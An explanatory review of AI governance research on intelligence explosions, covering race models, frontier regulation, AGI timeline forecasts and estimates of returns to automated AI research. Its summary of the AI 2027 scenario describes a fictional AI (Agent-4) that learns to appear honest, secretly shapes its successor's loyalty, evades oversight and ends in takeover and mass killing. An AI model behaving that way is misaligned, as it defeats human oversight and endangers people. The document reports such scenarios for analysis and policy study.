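# The return of research on governing an intelligence explosion and the world after AGI, 2024 to 2026

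## AI governance research before 2024: the early questions and the turn to regulation

AI governance covers the norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the research and policy work that tries to improve them. Most of that work deals with systems already in use. A smaller part deals with the possibility that AI progress will suddenly speed up because AI systems take over AI research. Societies might then have to decide who holds power and wealth once machines can do most human work. A small group of researchers, many at Oxford, studied this possible transition during the 2010s. Most of the field turned to rules for the AI models of the day between 2021 and 2023, and research on the transition picked up again from 2024.

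Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a skilled human can do, though authors define it differently. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) used the term for AI that can reason broadly across domains, and noted that such a system might in principle still reason less well than an adult. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. An intelligence explosion, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

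The last idea is the oldest, and the British statistician I. J. Good set it out in 1965 (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the argument back further, to a 1959 paper by Good and to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage.

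Much of the later research is an attempt to fill a gap in Good's reasoning. A machine that can design a better machine need not set off an explosion, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Progress would then slow even as the designers got smarter.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the subject to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He compared humanity's position to that of animals whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves. The Oxford Martin School (2014), announcing the book, wrote that humans have one advantage, the first move, and that Bostrom asked whether they could use it to make an intelligence explosion survivable. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book for *Futures* and found it clearer and more rigorous than anything before it.

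Bostrom also gave the field the concept of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into such an advantage. When technology moves slowly, a project six months ahead of its rivals is only slightly better equipped than they are, but the same lead could be overwhelming if years of progress fit into those six months.

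### What researchers asked before 2021

The early field of AI governance research was tiny. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had "almost a dozen" people. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe (2018) described the whole field as in its infancy.

Dafoe's agenda divided AI governance research into three areas. Research on the technical landscape covers what AI could do, how fast it might arrive and how hard it is to make safe. AI politics covers what firms, governments and publics will do as they compete for it. Ideal governance covers what they would build if they could cooperate. Dafoe compared the three to planning a new city, which needs someone who knows the price and strength of steel, someone to deal with quarrelling developers and residents,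 and someone to draw the master plan.

Dafoe listed an intelligence explosion as one of several routes to rapid progress, alongside sudden jumps in investment and the release of stockpiled computing power. He also cited sceptics such as the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued from the historical record that technological progress tends to be gradual, uneven and spread over many places. Still, he motivated the agenda with a scenario that would fit into discussions in 2026, asking what anyone should do if a leading laboratory concluded that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in strategic domains, possibly including AI research itself, within 6 to 24 months.

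One early worry was that laboratories in that position would race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

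If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so every team settles on a safety level of s = μ/(en), or on complete safety if that figure is above 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is one in two for two teams and four in five for five teams. Halving the enmity between the two teams reduces their chance of disaster to zero.

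Oddly, information about capabilities can raise the risk. Whether the same two hostile teams know only their own capabilities or each other's too, the formulas give a risk of two in three. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners than a team that knows nothing.

All this depends on two assumptions made by Armstrong and colleagues, that there is a single prize and that safety trades off smoothly against speed. Five years later, Dafoe still considered it an open question whether close races are the most dangerous, and pointed to an economic model in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart.

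*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes how a decisive strategic advantage could be both useful and dangerous. If advanced AI led to a cheap device capable of destroying humanity, an actor with such an advantage could stop the device from spreading where negotiation had failed. But the same advantage could let that actor determine the whole future. The paper adds that even without an intelligence explosion, automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of wider elites or the public. In separate work, Dafoe made a similar point about autonomous weapons, which would free a dictator from needing the consent of military officers, historically one check on leaders. Neither work resolves the tension between preventing catastrophe and avoiding concentrated power. Dafoe asked for the least intrusive arrangement that would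 keep the world stable, and conceded that it might require concentrating power.

AI can also cause harm without anyone intending it. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories direct attention to the last person or machine in a long causal chain. They proposed a third category, structural risk, in which technology changes the incentives that everyone faces. One of their examples was the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which on one disputed reading helped start the war, even though the trains ran as intended. A newer example was Uber's fatal self-driving car crash of 2018. The car detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because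 they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

Bostrom and colleagues began their case for sharing the gains from AI with fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so she has a claim on the benefits. They then argued that extreme growth makes generosity cheap. After about six doublings, the world economy would be 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, and 5% of output would pay every person alive $40,000 a year. Whether the rich give anything at all would then matter more than how generous they are on average. They also saw a reason to commit early, since almost everybody gains from an agreement that works like insurance while nobody knows who will win. The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal for AI companies to pledge part of any extraordinary profits in advance, applied the same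 logic.

Dafoe sketched four international institutions, of increasing strength, for avoiding or ending a race: an agency that sets safety standards, one that also verifies compliance and authorises sanctions, one that can enforce the rules itself, and one that holds a monopoly on the dangerous technology, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Bostrom and colleagues added that events might move so quickly that governments would need to change constitutions and agree on global arrangements far faster than they now ratify treaties. They also worried that if AI systems deserved votes and could copy themselves, a society would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the making of new persons, or let the rich buy elections by paying for copies.

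Most of this work consisted of open questions, and none of the 2018 papers contained a design that a government could have adopted. Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed part of the agenda and of the field. Bostrom and colleagues explicitly assumed that superintelligence would arrive this century and did not try to show that this was plausible.

### The turn to frontier AI regulation

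That made the work hard to use once governments started asking for advice. The European Commission proposed its AI Act, a general law on AI products, in April 2021. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable model GPT-4 in March 2023, and within months AI went from a specialist concern to a subject for heads of government. Officials wanted to know what a developer should test, what it should report and to whom. Researchers who could answer had a policy window, a period in which governments are ready to legislate. Such windows tend to be short, so it was reasonable to set aside a paper on the constitution of a world with superintelligence.

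*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), the central text of the turn to regulation, appeared in July 2023. It had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, not all of whom endorsed every claim. The paper drew on people already working in AI governance. Dafoe had thanked two of the leading authors, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, for their help with the 2018 agenda, and Markus Anderljung was head of policy at GovAI.

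In *Frontier AI regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They argued that such models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and capabilities spread. They proposed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to show regulators what developers were doing, and powers to make developers comply. The standards would include outside scrutiny and risk assessment before release.

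Governments soon took up much of this. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. Two days later, Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test such models. In December, EU negotiators agreed on an AI Act with duties for makers of powerful general-purpose models, a category the Commission's first draft had not singled out.

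The turn to regulation gave the field a defined object to regulate, a measurable threshold, public bodies with technical staff, and some legal duties, none of which a decade of work on superintelligence had produced. Not all of this lasted, as President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

The turn to regulation narrowed the field's view of the problem. Safeguards built around a model's release barely apply when an AI company uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Chan and colleagues found in 2026 that mandatory reporting frameworks still either cover AI research inside companies inadequately or fail to specify what companies should report. The AI Act also took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force, which is ordinary for a law of its size but would be far too slow if AI made years of progress in months.

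The question of who would hold power also largely dropped out of the discussion. The 2023 rules were meant to catch dangerous models in the hands of careless developers or malicious users. A company or government could comply with all of them while using a safe, well-tested model to entrench itself. Concentration of power came up mostly as an objection to regulation. Jeremy Howard of the AI research group Fast.ai argued in July 2023 that licensing powerful models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to have them. He was a guest that summer at GovAI's public discussion of the paper, recorded as GovAI's *Webinar* (2023). Bostrom and colleagues would have recognised the dilemma that measures to stop a dangerous technology from spreading also determine who keeps it.

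The older research continued during the turn to regulation. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, argued that the field should keep a broad scope, in proportion to the challenges. The same year, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman published a long analysis of lock-in, asking whether AGI would let one set of rulers or values persist almost indefinitely. In late June 2023, days before *Frontier AI Regulation* came out, Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy released a quantitative model of how quickly AI might go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. The model addressed whether improvements in AI would come faster than they got harder to find, a question Good had left open in 1965.

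## Short forecasts and company statements, 2023 to 2025

A draft of Davidson's model circulated from January 2023, and he presented it in March at a GovAI event, recorded as *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He thought AGI was unlikely by 2030 and would probably still be out of reach in 2035, but he expected the last stretch before it to be short.

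Davidson measured progress in effective compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system, adjusted for better algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. Once AI could do that first fifth, he expected effective compute to grow more than 5 times a year, and possibly 100 times, as investment rose and AI did more of the research. A 10,000-fold increase takes almost six years at 5 times a year and two years at 100 times. He put the chance of going from a fifth of tasks to all of them in less than a year at about 15%, and the chance of it taking more than five years at 40%. He thought superintelligence would probably follow AGI within a year, because AGI would supply an enormous research workforce. He warned that new arguments could easily change these probabilities.

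In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted an earlier date for AGI in "Situational Awareness", a long series of essays. OpenAI had dismissed him that April from its team for controlling superintelligence. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", defining it as models that could do the job of an AI researcher. He measured progress in powers of ten, combining growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, each about threefold a year, with the gains from giving models tools and time to think. Similar growth had led from GPT-2 in 2019, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4 in 2023, which he compared to a smart high-school student, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027. He thought automated researchers could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He also expected the American government to be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

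Good data supported the growth rates. The school comparison was Aschenbrenner's own, and the forecast depends heavily on it, because the trend doesn't show that one more jump is enough to automate research.

Company leaders offered dates without a forecasting model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer. He described a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". After an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he said it could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030.

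Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in "Reflections" on January 5, 2025 that his company was now confident it knew how to build AGI. VentureBeat (2025) noted that he gave no date. He did predict that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year. According to TIME, he also told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, and had written in September 2024 that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Three thousand days from then would end in late 2032. Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term", and in December 2024 he guessed that it would arrive sooner, and matter much less, than most people thought.

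Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was the most cautious of the three. In January 2025 he said a system with all the cognitive abilities people have was three to five years away, and in March he said five to ten. He did not publish how he reached these estimates either.

In March 2025 the nonprofit METR published estimates of AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR's researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to the models. The best model's horizon was about an hour. Horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and roughly every four months since 2024. If the doublings continue, the best horizon will reach a month of human work in mid-2029 at the slower rate, or in late 2027 at the faster one. But METR's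 tasks were tidier than most real work, so a one-month horizon on them would not imply that AI can replace an employee for a month.

### The logic of *AI 2027*

A month later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) turned this trend into a month-by-month story. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before, Eli Lifland was a leading competitive forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. The story draws on forecasting models, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains its models mainly to speed up AI research, and its Chinese rival DeepCent.

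The authors track the feedback with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain makes ten weeks of algorithmic progress in one week.

| Date in the story | System | Ability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Beats the best human coders on speed and cost | 4 |
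| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Does most of OpenBrain's research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Beats every human at AI research | 50 |

In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because experiments need computing power and Agent-3 lacks research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. OpenBrain then has its coders build training exercises for that skill. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people and make a year of algorithmic progress every week.

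The multiplier covers only algorithms, which the authors credit with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual pace, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. Faster research also runs into diminishing returns sooner. If human researchers would have hit a limit after five to ten years, a company working 100 times as fast would hit it in 18 to 37 days.

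The weakest step in the argument of AI 2027 is from automating coding to automating research taste. Code can be checked with tests, but AI 2027 acknowledges that good research judgement takes months to prove itself and leaves few examples to train on. If OpenBrain's exercises for teaching that judgement didn't work, research would run at a few times its normal speed, without an intelligence explosion. AI 2027 also says that the steps it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

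Speed also causes the crisis in the story. OpenBrain's training rewards success at hard tasks and can check honesty only in narrow areas, so Agent-4 learns to look honest. Its goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it secretly works to make its successor loyal to itself. The safety team finds evidence of this, which a whistleblower leaks in October 2027, and the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee. With DeepCent two months behind, the committee votes 6–4 on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings, one for each result.

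In the race ending, the committee lets development continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which is superintelligent by the end of 2027 and has the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 doesn't need a coup, because its advice is so good that officials come to depend on it. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, which both governments mistake for a peace deal, and in 2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Humans hold every public office until then, but *AI 2027* puts their last plausible chance of control in December 2027.

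In the slowdown ending, the committee cuts off Agent-4's copies from their shared memory, catches them telling contradictory lies and shuts them down. OpenBrain builds weaker models that reason in readable English, then works back up to superintelligence by April 2028. To protect the American lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government emergency powers over industry, to move rival companies' chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

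This time the AI obeys the committee, which now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Every member can read the others' exchanges with the AI, so nobody can secretly plot with its help. The 2028 election stays mostly fair because enough members vote to give both candidates the same assistance. In 2030 the American and Chinese AIs bring down the Chinese government in a bloodless coup, and countries join a world federation under obvious American control.

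That is the better of the two endings. It describes, with dates, how a committee gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. An appendix considers whether the committee would ever give up its power. Members who disagree could alert Congress, and control might then spread to Congress and eventually to the public. But members who want to rule, or who fear what investigators would find in their past, could use the AI to keep power indefinitely. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered both outcomes plausible and recommended neither ending of their story.

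### Whether the forecasts caused the research

Some of the most important new governance research neither came after these forecasts nor depends on them, which is evidence against the idea that the forecasts prompted the research.

The research organisation Forethought published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in March 2025, a month before *AI 2027*. The paper's main argument is that the research effort of AI systems could grow at least 25-fold a year once it matches the human total, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The argument holds whether AI catches up in 2027 or 2035. The paper opens with its reason for urgency, a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade, which is a much weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's or Amodei's.

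*AI 2027* in turn refers readers to Forethought's paper for the decisions that a society with superintelligence would face, and to its report on AI-enabled coups, published the same month as *AI 2027*, for how someone might seize power.

The forecasters and the governance researchers were often the same people. Davidson was the lead author of the coup report, which he wrote with Rose Hadshar and Finnveden, who had co-written the 2022 analysis of lock-in. Kokotajlo had helped Davidson explain his 2023 model, and had published his own scenario in August 2021. Alexander had described the model to a wide readership on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Funding for this kind of work also predated the short forecasts. Open Philanthropy employed Davidson to study how fast AI might progress, and in 2021 it published his report on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth.

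At least one forecast led to governance research. Kokotajlo's team followed *AI 2027* with a plan to avoid both of its endings, and Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported the team's call for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. The forecasts also reached readers that no governance paper had. Rodriguez and Cox wrote that millions of people had read *AI 2027*, including Vice President Vance.

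The influence of "Situational Awareness" is harder to judge. It appeared nine months before Forethought's paper, early enough to have affected what people worked on and what donors funded, but citations would not show that. Founders' accounts would also be weak evidence, since anyone starting an institute in 2025 had reason to mention the latest forecast. Most likely, the forecasts and the revival had a common cause. OpenAI's reasoning models of late 2024 made rapid progress look plausible to both forecasters and governance researchers, and the researchers already had a list of questions. The forecasts probably made the revival larger and faster, but they did not start it.

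### What company leaders stand to gain

When a chief executive says AGI is near, investors are part of the audience. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year when Altman wrote "Reflections". TIME reported that the company expected its annual losses to reach $14 billion by 2026 and its first profit only in 2029, so it needed investors to fund it for years before it made money. OpenAI employees added to the excitement by hinting about new models, and Fortune (2025) linked these hints to rumours that the company had already built AGI. Altman then told fans to lower their expectations. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest, because he was starting an investment firm focused on AGI.

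OpenAI also had a contractual reason to care about the term AGI. Microsoft, its largest backer, would lose access to OpenAI's models once AGI existed, and the two companies reportedly defined AGI as AI capable of earning the earliest investors $100 billion in profit. This gave Microsoft an interest in scepticism. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, said there was too much uncertainty to make any categorical declaration, which was a sensible position but also favoured Microsoft.

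But people without products to sell also shortened their forecasts. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined estimate was a 10% chance that AI could outperform humans at most tasks by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey the year before had put the 50% date 13 years later. METR sells no models, and Kokotajlo had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, even though refusing seemed likely to cost him his shares.

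This reply only partly succeeds, because the independent forecasters also take the companies' views into account. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave a little weight to company researchers who kept insisting that automated AI research was near. The researchers' survey also offers little support for the company leaders' forecasts. A 10% chance by 2027 is a good reason to prepare, but it is a much weaker claim than "almost certainly" by 2030.

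### How the forecasts have fared

Altman's prediction about agents came true at least in programming. By February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have since moved both earlier and later. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he explained that the story's dates had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and that they had accepted a less likely story so that it could be more detailed. Changes to their model in July 2025 made its median a year and a half later. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo expected automated coding in late 2029 and Lifland in early 2032. By then they defined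 automated coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo reported that his median had moved earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030, partly because both now thought METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months. The team judged at that point that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the story. The story was wrong to put OpenBrain far ahead of its American competitors, an error that matters for who ends up with power. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same team, the AI Futures Project, starts from the observation that several companies were close to the lead.

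In August the team's forecasts moved only slightly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that their use of METR's trend had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They added two other measures, the revenue of AI companies and how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

The largest revision came on November 10, 2026. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (possibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had given this less than a 4% chance even in their most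 aggressive forecast. All of them now expected 2027 to bring an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers. They put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assumed that nobody deliberately slows development.

The team published the update quickly and warned that it might contain errors. It relies mostly on one estimate for one company, and the team's simpler extrapolations still range from July 2027 to mid-2028. The model's forecast was also badly wrong within three months, which makes it poor support for any particular date, even though it erred by predicting slower progress than occurred.

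Forecasts by other informed people still differ widely. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Two weeks later, in Patel's "AI researchers debate what we should do next", the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median forecast for full automation.

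Part of this gap exists because the forecasts were about different things. Patel was forecasting what AI will be able to do, while full automation also requires people to put it to work. Davidson had separated the two in 2023, when he guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, and about ten to spread through most of the economy in practice. But better definitions will not close the whole gap, because Patel and Erdil also disagree about the feedback loop itself. Erdil gave only about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

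## How automated AI research could speed up AI progress

Patel and Erdil disagree about a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that makes AI software more efficient. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, which find the next improvements sooner. A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion that comes from this loop alone, through better algorithms, data and code, with no growth in computing hardware.

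Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of research tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power than current systems.

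Even 20 million researchers would achieve little if good ideas ran out quickly enough. Much of the recent work on the feedback loop tries to settle whether they would by using a single number, r, the returns to research effort.

### When the loop accelerates

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. Let R be the total research effort that people and machines have put into software so far. Both are scaled to equal 1 on the day AI takes over the research. In the simplest model, A = R^r, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles. Doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

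While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, the effort added each month depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run, which is proportional to A. That gives dR/dt = cA = cR^r, where c is a constant. The growth rate of A is r times the growth rate of R, or rcR^(r − 1). If r is below 1, this rate falls as research accumulates. If r is 1, the rate stays constant, and if it is above 1, the rate keeps rising on its own.

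The same equation gives the time until software improves ten times as fast as it did at the start. If g is the starting growth rate, this time is 0.9r/((r − 1)g). Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of AI training every four and a half months, which is about sixfold a year, or g = 1.79. Other estimates are as low as threefold a year, which would make the time about 60% longer.

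| r | Efficiency gain needed for a tenfold pace | Time if software starts at sixfold a year | Time if it starts at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,000,000-fold | 3.0 years | 4.9 years |
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.9 | 130-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Software may not have that much room to improve. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden assumed that after full automation, efficiency could rise by a factor of between a million and 10^16 before hitting effective limits. They equated this with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. If r = 1.2 and efficiency could rise only a millionfold, software would reach its limits just as the pace approached tenfold. Since returns must fall as the limits get close, the pace would probably never reach tenfold.

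Chan and colleagues, using a slightly different formula, also estimated that the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. They defined r as λ/β, where λ measures how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Averages from three areas of AI research gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and the first nine take 17 months in total, by which point the growth rate is more than ten times its starting level.

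The value of λ looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast, but large teams normally duplicate some of each other's work. The simpler model above in effect sets λ to 1. With r still at 1.39, it gives about 1.8 years.

Even if r is below 1, replacing thousands of researchers with millions would give progress a large one-off boost that could take a long time to fade. At r = 0.9, software would have to become about 500 times as efficient before its growth rate fell by half.

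### How firm the estimates are

Daniel Eth and Davidson examined the history of software progress in a March 2025 Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the report among the studies that found software progress would not have accelerated with a constant number of human researchers. Any explosion therefore has to come from AI enlarging the research workforce, and its strength depends on r.

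The most widely used estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with existing estimates of how quickly efficiency had improved. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Language models had the highest, with a 90% interval from about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two areas started at about 0.7 and 0.4, so the data there are compatible with a loop that fizzles out.

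Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. For example, a count of language papers leaves out the computer vision work that inspired residual connections, which modern language models rely on. Efficiency data are even more limited. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each area, so they had to assume steady progress.

They also estimated r from OpenAI's spending and staff after the release of ChatGPT. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its headcount 2.3-fold. Weighted by spending on each, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, while training efficiency improved threefold. That implies an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold for an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues used similar data and estimated r at 1.

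All these estimates come from years when companies were adding computing power very quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that some gains credited to software may have come from the extra hardware, in which case r would be lower once hardware stopped growing. They also say r might be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and because a smarter AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

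So r is probably near 1, but the evidence isn't reliable enough to show whether it is above or below 1. The year-and-a-half figure is best read as what would happen if the more favourable estimates were right and nothing else got in the way.

### Whether researchers can do without more compute

The most disputed obstacle is a shortage of computing power for experiments. A thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips would each have a thousandth as much compute for testing their ideas. Better researchers might make up for this by designing smaller experiments and skipping the hopeless ones, but they would still need to run some experiments to find out whether their ideas work.

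Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what it does to the condition for an explosion:

- If σ is above 1, researchers can replace compute well enough that r above 1 is still sufficient.
- If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's share of research spending must be above 1. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which cuts all their estimates of r to below 1.
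- If σ is below 1, compute eventually caps research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that a constant human workforce could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Even if compute limits how much AI research can speed up, the limit could be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considered a standard model with σ at about 0.83, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That would rule out endless acceleration, but 30 years of software progress in one year would still be enough to worry a government.

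Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. On a simple reading, compute easily replaces labour, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

The result reverses if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute was getting cheaper. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that they could not substitute labour for them. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra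 experiments.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on each company's research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. A later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way.

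One argument against a hard cap, raised by a commenter on Davidson's post, is that the ratio of researchers to compute has historically changed by several orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson replied that this was a good objection to the simple model, but thought it had less force if near-frontier experiments are what count.

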